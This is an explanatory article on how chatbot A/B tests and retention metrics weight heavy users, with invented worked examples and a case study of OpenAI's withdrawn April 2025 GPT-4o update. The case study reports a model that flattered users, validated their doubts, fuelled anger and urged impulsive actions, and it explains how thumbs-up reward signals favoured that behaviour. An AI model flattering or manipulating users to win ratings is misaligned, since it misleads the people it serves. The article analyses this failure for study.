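# Engagement A/B tests and retention metrics as implicit votes weighted toward heavy users

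## What an A/B test measures and why it works like a vote

In an A/B test, a company gives a new version of a product to a random selection of its live users, leaves other users on the current version, and compares what the two groups do. Search engines and shopping sites ran such tests for years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Chatbot companies now use them to help decide which version of a model everyone gets. For example, OpenAI had favourable A/B results when it launched the April 2025 update of its GPT-4o model, which it withdrew within days.

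An A/B test often compares versions of a product based on data from people's use of it, such as how many messages they send and whether they come back the next week. Their use is an implicit vote in the sense that it affects which version is chosen, although nobody asks them which they prefer. These votes are unequal, because a person who opens the chatbot every day produces far more data than a person who opens it once a month, and a person who has given up on it produces none.

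### From random assignment to launch

Suppose a company has trained a new version of its chatbot and wants to know whether to replace the old one with it. Software randomly assigns each user in the test to one of two groups, called arms, and keeps them there until the test ends. The treatment arm gets the new version and the control arm keeps the current one. Users usually don't know that a test is under way.

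*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), a catalogue of the mistakes that Microsoft's teams made in reading their experiments, explains why random assignment matters. Seasons, competitors' moves and other launches affect both arms alike, so a difference between the arms must come from the new version. If the company let people opt in instead, the volunteers would probably be its keenest users, who would send more messages than everyone else on either version.

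After a week or two, analysts compute a metric for each arm, a number that summarises what its users did. Suppose the metric is the share of users who come back within seven days, and it is 40% in the control arm and 41% in the treatment arm. Random groups can differ by chance, so the analysts calculate how often they would see a gap of at least one point if both versions had the same effect on the return rate. With 1,000 users in each arm, this would happen about two times in three. With 50,000 in each arm, it would happen about once in 800. This probability is the p-value, and by a common convention, which Microsoft's analysts follow, a result is statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or lower. Statistical significance doesn't show that a result is important or desirable. With enough users, a company can detect a difference too small to matter, and a highly significant gain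 can still be in the wrong metric.

According to Dmitriev and colleagues, most teams at Microsoft compute hundreds of metrics for an experiment but use only a handful to decide whether to launch. Teams use some of the others to check that the test itself worked. For example, if the company planned an even split and one arm has clearly more users than the other, something went wrong with the sampling, and the result is usually worthless. Others are guardrails, such as page load time, which the team does not expect to improve but will not let the change damage badly. The headline metric must respond to the change during a short test and also indicate how satisfied users will be, and how the business will do, in the long run. The results do not bind the company, which can launch a version that lost its test or shelve one that won.

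### Ratings, returns and departures

Some metrics come from explicit feedback, such as a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a choice between two answers. Others come from behaviour, such as engagement metrics, which measure use by messages sent, days of activity or length of conversation. Explicit feedback is closer to an opinion, but the user is rating a single answer and may not know that it came from a version being tested.

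Retention is the share of a defined group of users who come back within a set time. If 1,000 people sign up on March 1 and 350 of them use the product again by March 8, seven-day retention is 35%. Churn means that users stop using the product. A company with a free chatbot can rarely observe churn directly, because people who lose interest seldom close their accounts. It has to infer churn from inactivity, and it chooses how long the inactivity must last. Someone who writes once a month has churned under a one-week rule but not under a two-month rule. The monthly counts in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) include only people who sent a message in the seven days before the month began, so a person whose only conversation was on the 10th is not counted.

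Companies also track daily active users, the number of different people who use the product on a given day. A chatbot with 1,000 users who each use it one day in ten has about 100 daily active users. If a new version drove away 800 of them and led the other 200 to use it every other day, the figure would still be about 100.

The choice of metric can reverse the conclusion of an A/B test. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a test on the home page of MSN, Microsoft's news site, in which a team moved a block of links from near the bottom to a higher position. Clicks on the block rose by 74%, but the number of times people saw it rose by 200%, so its click-through rate (the share of displays that lead to a click) fell by 40%. Revenue also rose, and they count the change as a good one.

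### Votes of unequal weight

An election adds up many small acts by a fixed rule and gives everyone the same outcome, including people who voted the other way or didn't vote. An A/B test that ends in a launch works the same way. The people in the test supply the acts, the metric is the rule for adding them up, and everyone gets the winning version, whether or not they took part.

The rule need not give each person one vote. For a metric that adds up use, such as total messages, the weighting has an exact form. Sort the users into groups. Write *s* for the share of the control arm's messages that a group sends, and *d* for the percentage by which the new version changes that group's messages. If both arms contain the same mix of groups, the overall percentage change *D* is

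*D* = *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + *s*₃*d*₃ + …

When the new version changes everyone's use by the same percentage, a group with share *s* of total use accounts for the same share of the overall change, so *s* is the group's usage weight.

Suppose half the users send 80% of the messages, and the new version leads them to send 2% more. The other half send the remaining 20%, and the new version leads them to send 5% fewer. Then *D* is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5, a gain of 0.6%, and the new version wins. If we instead average each person's percentage change, the same behavior gives a fall of 1.5%, and the new version loses.

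A large weight gives a heavy user (someone who uses the product on most days) only potential influence. If that user sends the same number of messages on either version, their *d* is zero and they push the result neither way. A metric weighted toward heavy users therefore does not by itself prove that they decided a particular test. Some metrics don't weight people by volume. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend computing a ratio such as the click-through rate for each user and then averaging over users, which counts everyone in the test equally, however active they are. Frequent users are still more likely to be included in a short test, because they are more likely to use the product while it runs.

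Unequal weights matter more because evidence suggests that heavy and light users often use a product for different things. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) studied six months of conversations by about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot in 2024. People active on 26 days or more sent more messages per conversation than people active on ten days or fewer, and they used the chatbot more for professional work. Programming made up 5.1% of the least active group's conversations and 8.9% of the most active group's, while travel fell from 3.2% to 1.2%. These differences were present from the start of a person's use, so light users were not simply heavy users at an earlier stage.

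Heavy users also differ from one another. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) applied automatic classifiers for signs of emotional involvement, such as pet names, to the conversations of roughly 6,000 of ChatGPT's heaviest users. Most of these users rarely triggered the classifiers, but the top tenth included a few who did so in more than half of their conversations.

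### Where the comparison with voting fails

Unlike voters, people in an A/B test do not know that they are voting, so they cannot weigh the choice, abstain on principle or think about what would be better for other people. Each person sees only one version and cannot compare it with the other. The test compares groups of users, so one person's behavior, such as sending twelve messages on a Tuesday, cannot be read as a vote for either version.

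More seriously, behaviour may not express a preference between versions at all. In another MSN experiment that Dmitriev and colleagues describe, links on the home page opened in a new browser tab for the treatment arm and in the same tab for the control arm. The treatment arm loaded the home page 7.8% fewer times. This was because control users who wanted to return to the home page pressed the back button, which loaded it again, while treatment users still had it open in the old tab. An analyst who counted page loads as votes would have wrongly concluded that people were losing interest in the site. Similarly, a chatbot user who gets a wrong answer and has to ask again sends more messages than one who gets the right answer at once.

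Habit is another reason for caution. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individuals changed very little over their months with Copilot. The complexity of their messages rose by 6% to 10%, and the share of tasks they completed rose by 2% at most. The differences between frequent and infrequent users were about ten times as large. The study did not compare versions, so it cannot show how far a new model would shift anyone's use. It does suggest that much of the use a metric records is routine, such as the same emails and homework done on whichever version is running. Random assignment spreads those routines evenly over the two arms, so the test can still soundly measure how a version changes use, but concluding that users want that version requires a separate argument.

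### A population of 1,000

The more unevenly people use a product, the further the weights depart from one person, one vote. The best recent figures for the United States come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, which Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) describe in *Americans and AI 2026*. Pew's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 51% of adults do not use chatbots, 25% use them several times a week or less, 8% about once a day, 12% several times a day and 4% almost constantly. About half of chatbot users therefore say they use them daily.

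Volume can be even more concentrated than frequency of use. Among people with personal OpenAI accounts, fewer than 1% of active users had used Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work, over a four-week period in mid-2026. Yet *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that Codex produced 16.5% of all the tokens generated for these accounts by Codex and ChatGPT together. An agent writes a lot for each request, so this share overstates how often those people used it, but a metric based on output would still give them that much weight. The number of messages varies less in workplaces, where workers at the 95th percentile of use send six times as many as the median worker, according to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025).

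No company has published the full distribution of use behind a chatbot test, so this example calculates the weights for an invented population of 1,000 people.

| Group | People | Days on which each person uses the chatbot | Messages per active day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 100 | 90% of days | 20 |
| Weekly users | 300 | one day in seven | 5 |
| Monthly users | 600 | one day in thirty | 3 |

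Here, the daily users are the heavy users and the other 900 people are light users. These terms describe only how often people use the chatbot. A monthly user may depend on it for an important letter to the tax office, while a daily user may just be passing the time.

The population in the table does not represent any real product. Heavy users make up a tenth of it, compared with about half of chatbot users in the Pew survey, and the gap in messages between heavy and typical users is far wider than in OpenAI's workplace data. But Pew asked about chatbots in general, and people may use one product daily and another hardly at all. Usage of a single product can look much more like the table. Hicke and Tomlinson found that many Copilot users were active on only a few days, with a long tail of very active users. The size of the heavy group also limits how lopsided a vote can get. Heavy users'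 share of the vote can be at most twice their share of users when they are half the population, and at most ten times when they are a tenth.

If every person counted once, the 100 daily users would supply 10% of a test's result. Their actual share depends on whom the company enrols, which metric it chooses and how it handles people who stop coming.

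## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

No company has published enough to calculate these shares for a real chatbot test, but OpenAI described one test in some detail after the launch that followed it went badly. In late April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Users in the A/B test had seemed to like it. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after finishing the rollout.

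OpenAI explained what happened in a short statement on April 29, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and in a longer one on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the New York Times that November, adds recollections from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

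### Four kinds of check

By the time of its May 2 post, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, it tested many small training changes separately, combined them into a single candidate, and put the candidate through four kinds of checks.

OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the candidate on prepared questions in areas such as maths, coding and chat, with no users involved. It treated the scores as a stand-in for how useful people would find the model. In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked with the candidate at length and judged whether it was helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

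Safety evaluations could block a launch. They mostly covered the harm a malicious user might do with the model's help, but also the model's answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested its most capable new models for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It measured hallucination (the invention of facts) and deception too, but mostly to track progress over time. No pre-launch evaluation tested specifically for sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

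Once a candidate model had passed safety checks and looked like an improvement, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. OpenAI says it used these tests to measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns.

Each metric draws its votes from a different group of users. Thumbs ratings come from users who choose to click. Side-by-side preferences come from users who pick between two answers that ChatGPT shows them. Usage patterns come from everyone in the test, including people who never rate anything. OpenAI has not said which usage patterns it counted, or how it combined the three kinds of metric to reach a decision. A side-by-side comparison shows which of two answers a person prefers at that moment, but not which version they would rather use for a month.

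### The new reward signal

Users' ratings also helped to train the version that OpenAI then tested. In the last stage of training, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and software scores each one with a set of reward signals. Training then makes the model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. Some reward signals measure correctness or safety, and others measure whether users like the answer. OpenAI chooses the weight of each signal.

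The April update added a reward signal built from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI calls it "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that its combined changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI has not said what the primary signal measures or how much weight the new one had.

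Adding a new training signal can weaken the influence of an existing one, even if the existing one doesn't change. Suppose a user describes a business plan, and the model can reply with criticism or praise. The primary signal gives criticism 8 points and praise 6, while the thumbs signal gives criticism 5 and praise 9. With the primary signal alone, training favours criticism. If the thumbs signal makes up a quarter of the total score, criticism still leads by 7.25 to 6.75. If it makes up a third, the two tie at 7, and above a third, training favours praise.

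The example also shows how changes that look harmless individually can cause trouble together. Suppose a second change adds 0.6 points to any reply that praises the user. Alone, it leaves criticism ahead by 8 to 6.6. Combined with a thumbs signal that supplies a quarter of the total, it puts praise ahead by 7.35 to 7.25.

The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

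According to One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion*, OpenAI's staff said in public and in private that the sycophancy came at least partly from overreacting to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They denied any intention to manipulate people's feelings.

### The decision to launch

Before the launch, offline evaluations looked generally good, and the A/B test suggested that the people who tried the new version liked it. But some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its change in tone and style. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing, although the company had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for a while.

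OpenAI says it could either hold the update back because of the testers' subjective impressions or release it because of the positive evaluations and A/B results. It released the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers knew the Model Spec and could judge the new version against the behaviour OpenAI wanted, while each user in the test could judge only whether an answer pleased them.

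OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and did little to announce it. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* criticised the company for explaining so little, and OpenAI later agreed that its release notes had lacked detail. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved GPT-4o's intelligence and personality.

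Users began complaining at once. On April 25 a user on X wrote that GPT-4o had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and Altman agreed and promised to fix it, as The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) recounts. The model told one user, who was joking, that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. It appeared to reassure another who claimed to have saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. OpenAI says that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

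OpenAI spent two days watching usage, user feedback and other internal signals, and on Sunday, April 27, it concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, to reduce the damage quickly. It began a full rollback on Monday, April 28, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, Altman wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

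### What employees told reporters

OpenAI's posts describe a single candidate, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers created numerous versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They narrowed these down to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, which the company then tested on live users. The best performer was a version known inside the company as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

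This adds detail to what OpenAI had called usage patterns. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters on the record that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used the product, over the objections of colleagues who wondered why it mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure within the company. The claim that HH raised the daily return rate rests on the four employees' accounts, because OpenAI has not published the figure.

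Choosing the best of several candidates creates two problems that testing one candidate against the current version does not. First, the winner's lead is partly luck. If five candidates are equally good and the random error in each result has a standard deviation of one point, the highest result will on average overstate that candidate's quality by about 1.2 points. Second, the company will favour whatever raises the metric. If the candidates are equally useful but some flatter people more, and flattery brings people back, the company will tend to choose the most flattering one, even if nobody intended to reward flattery.

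The employees also described the internal objections in stronger terms. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the spot checks. One member said that HH seemed off to them because it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts may be accurate if the team discussed the problem on Slack but did not record it as a formal finding. Even then, some people whose job was to judge the model's tone knew what was wrong before the launch.

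The two accounts also describe the version that replaced HH differently. OpenAI calls it an earlier version with more balanced responses. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was GG, which OpenAI had released in late March and which was also sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains over earlier versions in maths, science and coding.

Altman's statements support the employees. On April 27 he wrote that "the last couple of" updates, not just the latest, had made the personality too sycophantic. In March, he and other leaders had also received a stream of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody had before and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. "More balanced" may still be accurate as a comparison with HH.

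The control arm was probably using GG, the current version at the time. If so, the test measured how people responded to HH compared with a version that already flattered them, and it could not show how either version compared with a candid one. When a company tests each new version only against the last, small changes can add up to a large one that no single test measures.

In the Wall Street Journal, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) described OpenAI's wider use of such signals in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, which covers GPT-4o in general and not the April test. Their story, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on side-by-side comparisons that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. OpenAI's own tests produced a metric called the "win rate". Employees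 could see on internal dashboards how much GPT-4o added to daily active users, and one person who worked on the model described the effect of training on user signals as a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

### What nobody has published

OpenAI calls the test small but has not said how many people took part. The company had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a test on 0.1% of them would include 500,000 people. In the earlier example of return rates, 50,000 people in each arm were enough to detect a gain of one percentage point reliably. The test may therefore have been large enough to measure its metrics accurately, whether or not they were good metrics.

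The length of the test is also unknown. If employees are right that HH made people more likely to come back daily, the test must have run for at least two days. A test of a few days can measure whether people come back the next day, but not whether they still use the product three months later.

No one has published the size of HH's lead on any metric, the number of rival candidates, or the results for heavy and light users separately. It is also unknown how many people in either arm stopped using ChatGPT, or whether OpenAI tried to count them. OpenAI has not said who made the final decision or whether they saw the results broken down by type of user.

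Some of this may exist in records that OpenAI has had to gather for investigators. On June 12, 2026, a bipartisan coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). The subpoena does not by itself make those records public.

### Why a sycophantic version did well in the test

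There are three main explanations for HH's success. Users in general may like flattery in the short run. The metrics may have been unable to detect sycophancy. Or heavy users may have liked the new version and outweighed light users who did not. More than one of these can be true, but they predict different results for heavy and light users.

| Explanation | Heavy users in the test | Light users in the test |
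|---|---|---|
| People like flattery at first | Use and ratings rise, then fade | Use and ratings rise, then fade |
| The metrics cannot register sycophancy | Use and ratings hold up, even among people who dislike the flattery | The same |
| Heavy users outweighed light users | Use and ratings rise | Use and ratings fall |

Since OpenAI has not published results for either group, the evidence for each explanation is indirect.

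OpenAI's first post comes closest to the explanation that flattery pleases users only in the short run. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. One compliment may please someone who would find the twentieth absurd. A thumbs-up records the reaction to a single answer, so a model trained on many thumbs-ups can learn to give compliments that people like individually but dislike when repeated. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH after the launch also concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

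The speed of the backlash complicates this explanation. People complained within a day of the rollout, so at least some did not need weeks to tire of the flattery. If the test lasted two days or more, some people in it probably noticed the flattery too. The published record does not show whether most people in the test liked the new version and the complaints came from a minority, or whether many disliked it in ways that the metrics did not pick up.

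Reactions after a launch can also differ from reactions in a test, even if both groups of users have the same tastes. Someone in the test saw only one version, usually without knowing that it was new, and had no particular reason to discuss it. After the launch, people compared screenshots and learned that the model was praising everyone. A user who enjoyed hearing that their idea was brilliant might stop enjoying it after learning that the soggy cereal cafe got a similar response.

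OpenAI says that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show in enough detail how the model was performing on sycophancy, and that its offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch it. Thumbs-up data do not distinguish a correct answer from an undeserved compliment, and retention data do not distinguish a person who returns the next day because the chatbot fixed their code from one who returns because it called them a genius.

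Usage metrics are especially poor at recording mild dislike. Someone who finds the flattery irritating but needs help with a report will probably still open ChatGPT the next morning. They may even send an extra message asking it to stop, which would increase their use. The test would register their dislike only if they clicked thumbs-down, preferred the other answer in a comparison, or used the product less.

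HH may have won because of its sycophancy, its other strengths, or both. It may well have had other strengths, since the company had chosen the finalists for their scores on intelligence and safety, and Altman said that the recent updates had "some very good parts". The A/B test compared complete versions, so it could not show which changes users were responding to. If flattery did raise ratings or return rates, the metrics counted a fault as an improvement, which is worse than failing to detect it.

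The training made this harder to detect because OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to help test it. If users tend to reward flattery, the training will teach the model to flatter, and the model will then get good ratings in the test. The A/B test was therefore not a fully independent check on the new reward signal.

Sycophancy could be measured in other ways. Anthropic, a rival company, had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. So OpenAI had a written standard but no test for it before launch. The expert testers did notice that something was wrong, so OpenAI failed partly because it did not measure sycophancy and partly because it gave too little weight to qualitative evidence. It has since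 promised to let such evidence block a launch.

Heavy users may well have supplied more than their share of the test's results, because they are more likely to appear in a short test and have more chances to rate answers. But if heavy and light users both liked HH, it would have won under any weighting.

Suppose heavy users are a tenth of the people in a test but send half the messages, and the new version leads them to send 9% more. Total messages will rise unless light users send at least 9% fewer, but the average person's percentage change will be negative if light users send more than 1% fewer. Heavy users would therefore decide the result only if light users' messages fell by between 1% and 9%. Nobody has published evidence that light users' messages fell at all.

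Daily return, the one usage metric that employees mention, also gives heavy users less room to raise the result than a count of messages would, because a person who already opens ChatGPT every day cannot return more often. In the invented population of 1,000, the daily users skip about 10 days in every 100, while the monthly users skip about 97. If HH raised daily return, the gain came from days that people would otherwise have skipped. Those people could still have been mostly fairly frequent users, since a slightly better product might turn someone who comes five days a week into someone who comes six. The reported result doesn't show whether the gain came mostly from frequent or infrequent users.

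OpenAI's explanation gives little direct support to the idea that its tests gave heavy users more weight. Its criticism of "short-term feedback" is about when it measured people's reactions, and its criticism of the A/B signals is about what it measured. Neither is about whose reactions counted most. In its first post, OpenAI acknowledges that one default personality cannot suit 500 million people a week, but it does not say that the test favoured some of them over others.

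The reaction after the launch also fits poorly with the idea that heavy users wanted flattery and light users did not. The loudest critics followed ChatGPT closely enough to discuss its updates online, which few people who open a chatbot once a month would do. Dozens of people posted examples on the ChatGPT section of Reddit, and others objected on OpenAI's developer forum. In one thread there, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a critic described the unearned praise as manipulation and said that a post on Twitter was not enough accountability. But nobody has measured how often these critics used ChatGPT, so they may not have been heavy users.

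Other engaged users wanted a warmer model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. According to the story that Low reposted, one user wrote that the upgrade had "killed off" a friend. These users were not asking for HH, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier, but their complaints show that enthusiasts disagreed about how a chatbot should talk. Heavy users as a group could have pushed the April test in either direction or, if they were divided, hardly at all.

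The complaints that helped end the update were also an unequal vote. The people who complained knew what they were voting on, unlike the people in the A/B test, but they were self-selected. Most of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users said nothing in public, and OpenAI has not published figures on whether they used ChatGPT more or less during the few days they had the sycophantic version.

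## Enrolling users: why frequent users are over-represented

A company can measure only the people who use its product while a test is running, and frequent users are the most likely to do so. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a website that has 200 users. Half of them visit every day, and each of the others has a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test enrols all 100 daily visitors and about 50 of the others, so daily visitors make up about two-thirds of the sample but only half of the site's users.

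Random assignment doesn't correct this. It spreads the 150 visitors evenly over the two arms, so the arms resemble each other, but neither resembles the full 200. Wang and colleagues call the resulting error heavy-user bias.

The imbalance depends on how long the test runs. Suppose a person has probability *p* of using the product on any given day. They stay away for one day with probability 1 − *p*, and for *k* days in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. They therefore appear in a *k*-day test with probability

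1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The occasional visitors in the example have a 75% chance of appearing in a two-day test and a 99% chance in a seven-day test, so a week-long test nearly corrects their under-representation. Most of the imbalance comes from people who visit much less often. Someone who stopped using the product before the test began has *p* = 0 and never enters the test.

### Seven days with 1,000 people

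The invented population of 1,000 has many such people. Besides its 100 daily and 300 weekly users, it has 600 monthly users, who open the chatbot on one day in thirty. The formula gives these expected numbers for tests of different lengths:

| Length of test | Daily users enrolled | Weekly users enrolled | Monthly users enrolled | Daily users' share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 90 | 43 | 20 | 59% |
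| 7 days | 100 | 198 | 127 | 24% |
| 14 days | 100 | 265 | 227 | 17% |
| 28 days | 100 | 296 | 368 | 13% |

In the seven-day test, daily users make up 24% of the sample but only 10% of the population. The other 473 monthly users don't open the chatbot that week, so they don't affect the result.

The formula assumes that a person's use on one day is independent of their use the day before. Real use often comes in bursts, such as a student's in exam season, which makes a test more likely to miss someone altogether. Enrollment also depends on when the test runs. Wang, Huang and Han (2025) point out in *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* that a weekend test will over-represent people who have the weekend off.

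Longer tests would help, but companies rarely run them. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, who put the typical length at between three days and three months. An earlier review of 13 organisations, which they cite, found that most tests last two weeks or less. Masoero, Beraha and colleagues (2024), in *Improved prediction of future user activity in online A/B testing*, explain that tests are expensive to maintain, and that a long test leaves more people dissatisfied if the new version is worse and delays the launch if it is better. They propose using the first few days of a test to predict how many new people will turn up later, so that a company can decide whether to wait.

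### How far the estimate is off

Wang and colleagues worked out the exact error for a common type of metric, which divides the total activity of an arm's users by the number of users and the number of days, such as messages per user per day. Chatbot companies use similar metrics. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026), which describes a system that suggests opening messages to chatbot users, reports average sessions per user, counting only users who encountered the system during the test.

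Suppose a new version leads everyone to send one more message on each day they use the chatbot. On an average day, 153 of the 1,000 people use it, so if all 1,000 had the new version, they would send an average of 153 extra messages a day. The true effect is therefore 0.153 extra messages per person per day.

Now suppose the company runs a seven-day test. (Splitting people into two arms would halve the counts without changing the argument.) The 425 people who turn up send all of the extra messages, because the 575 who stay away send none. But the analysts see only 425 users, so they divide 153 by 425 and get 0.36, which is 2.4 times the true effect. In general,

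estimated effect = true effect ÷ share of users enrolled

Here the share is 0.425, and 0.153 ÷ 0.425 = 0.36.

Wang and colleagues also show that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*k* when the user base includes people who hardly ever visit, so doubling the length of the test only halves the error. In the invented population, the estimate is 135% too high after seven days, 69% too high after 14 and 31% too high after 28. After that, the error falls faster than 1/*k*, because even the monthly users have mostly visited. A real product also has people who visit twice a year, so the error would last longer.

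For this type of metric, heavy-user bias changes the size of the absolute effect but not its sign, because dividing by a positive share cannot turn a gain into a loss. The percentage difference between the arms also stays the same, since the same share divides both totals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a programme for improving chatbots in live use, reports its test results as percentage lifts of this kind. The error matters more when a company uses the absolute gain to forecast a launch's effect. If the company multiplied 0.36 by its whole user base, it would expect more than twice as many extra messages as it would get.

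Even without the error, frequent users would have a larger vote, because the true effect in this formula is an average that weights people by how many days they are active. In the example, daily users are 10% of the population but send 90 of the 153 extra messages each day, so they account for 59% of the true effect. Wang and colleagues call an estimate biased when it differs from this weighted average.

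### When the sign changes

Averaging within each person first, as Dmitriev and colleagues recommend, comes closer to giving each user an equal vote. In *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing*, a study from eBay, Nie, Yuan and colleagues (2019) call this kind of average "a fairness metric". But only users who turn up during the test have any weight, and heavy-user bias can reverse the test's result with this type of metric.

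Suppose the metric is each user's messages per active day, averaged over users. On average, the new version leads daily users to send two more messages per active day and monthly users to send half a message fewer, and weekly users don't change. Across all 1,000 people, the average change is (100 × 2 − 600 × 0.5) ÷ 1,000, a fall of 0.1 messages. A seven-day test enrols all of the daily users but only 127 of the monthly users, so the average change in the sample is (100 × 2 − 127 × 0.5) ÷ 425, a rise of 0.32. The test would have to run for 33 days before the average turned negative.

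Wang, Huang and Han describe a nine-day test of 333,870 people on the social media platform WeChat whose conclusion depended on how long it ran. WeChat tried a search algorithm that favoured content users had consumed in the previous week. After four days the new algorithm had a statistically significant lead in the click-through rate of search results, but from the fifth day on the lead was indistinguishable from zero.

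Wang, Huang and Han divided the participants into eight groups by how much content they consumed. The heaviest groups' share of the sample fell during the test, while the share of dormant users rose. The algorithm had more history for heavy users, so it probably helped them more. The researchers think this partly explains the early lead. They consider it unlikely that people's reactions shifted as they got used to the algorithm, because the change was hard to notice.

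They also examined 600 other WeChat tests that had run for more than three weeks on average and whose results had settled. Companies commonly stop a test once it has enough people to detect an effect of a chosen size. The researchers counted a sample as resembling the target population if, by that point, even the least active type of user had at least an 80% chance of having appeared. More than 70% of the tests met this standard, so the bias was a serious threat in fewer than a third. These tests may not be typical, because they were ones that staff had happened to leave running. Products that people use less often would also take longer to reach the standard. In the invented population, monthly users would not have an 80% chance of appearing until the 48th day.

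By stopping at the usual point, WeChat would have counted 11.3% of the ineffective changes as gains and detected only 35.6% of the effective ones. Waiting until the sample met the 80% standard would have improved those figures to 8.8% and 48.9%, although some of the improvement may come from having more data. In 2025 WeChat added a tool to its testing system that shows staff how representative a sample is. Tests averaged 8.21 days in the year before and 9.91 days in the year after.

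Other evidence suggests that reversals are uncommon. The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign. Across 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But this evidence also leaves out people who stay away for the whole test. If a change affects them differently, the difference cannot be detected from the test data alone, and Sigerson and colleagues list this among the industry's unsolved problems.

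A change in who is in the sample can also be mistaken for a change in how people react. An analyst who saw the WeChat lead disappear might conclude that people had tired of a novelty, and could check this by comparing people by how many days they have used the new version. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), which analyses a test on MSN's home page, warns that this comparison has the same weakness, because the people with five days of exposure are probably the most loyal users. In a seven-day test on the invented population, about 97 of the daily users would be active on at least five days, and probably nobody else would.

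### The jackknife correction

The error shrinks predictably, so analysts can estimate it from the test itself. Wang and colleagues use the jackknife, a statistical method that repeats a calculation with part of the data left out. Suppose the estimate after *k* days is about *a* + *b*/*k*, where *a* is the true effect and *b* is an unknown number that sets the size of the bias. Multiplying this estimate by *k* gives *ka* + *b*. Multiplying the estimate from a test one day shorter by *k* − 1 gives (*k* − 1)*a* + *b*. Subtracting the second from the first removes *b* and leaves *a*.

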